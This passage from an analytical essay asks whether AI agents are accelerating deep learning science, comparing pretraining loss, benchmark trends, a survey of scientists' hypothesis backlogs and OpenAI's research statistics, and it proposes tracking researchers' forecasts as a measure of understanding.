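Techkoll reports that OpenAI's progress on two other measures, Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's index, didn't speed up when the loss began falling faster. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in December. Benchmark scores also depend on how well a model uses long answers to work through a problem, so they can improve when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved at this skill before 2026 and in pretraining afterwards, which could have kept the overall trend fairly steady.

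Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says greatly improved capabilities but barely changed loss. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also began falling faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The two companies used different test data, so their loss figures aren't comparable.

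The loss of a company's models can therefore improve much faster while their benchmark scores stay on trend, or the reverse. Both measure how well models perform, so there is even less reason to expect either to improve at the same pace as researchers' understanding of the models.

### More ideas than tests

For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists from many fields in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work in about 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

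A backlog can grow even when research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests 14. The backlog grows by six a month, although the laboratory is testing 40% more than before. The survey figures can't show whether the hypotheses in the backlog are worth testing.

Deep learning may differ because agents can run many small experiments overnight, as in the grokking sweep. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although its compute had also grown. Researchers may therefore be able to test hypotheses about small networks quickly, and the delay may come afterwards, when someone has to interpret the results. They still have to wait for compute to test hypotheses that require training a large model.

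### No measure of understanding

None of these figures covers deep learning science separately. OpenAI measures output by lines of code, experiments and scores on a capabilities index, and no laboratory appears to publish a measure of how fast researchers' understanding of neural networks is improving.

The closest figure is the number of weeks of work contributed to safety and alignment at OpenAI, which rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The figure doesn't show whether each person worked faster, and much safety work, such as building monitoring systems, isn't deep learning science.

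OpenAI's September report also shows how quickly a company can redirect compute. In August, new security rules cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59.2% in a week. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the cut. Limiting one line of capabilities research may therefore free little compute for the science of deep learning unless the company reserves that compute for it.

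Benchmarks and loss curves measure progress in capabilities, but there is no comparable measure of progress in understanding, which biases comparisons between the two. If agents had doubled the pace of both this year, the gain in understanding might have gone unnoticed, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the science of deep learning was falling behind. It would also be a mistake to assume that OpenAI's success rates apply equally to the science, because they leave out many of the tasks most like it.

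Counting solved problems wouldn't quickly show whether research had sped up. Simon and colleagues expect their ten open problems to take about a decade, an average of one a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, there is a 26% chance of two or more in any given year, so two solutions in one year would be weak evidence that agents had doubled the pace.

Testing predictions would give results sooner. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but has no theory for predicting what they will be. Before each large training run, researchers could record which abilities and failures they expect and when in training they expect each to appear. Improvement in these forecasts from one model to the next would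 be some evidence of growing understanding, especially if the forecasts came from an explanation rather than from extending a curve. Comparing forecasts by researchers with and without agents would help to show whether the agents were responsible for the improvement.
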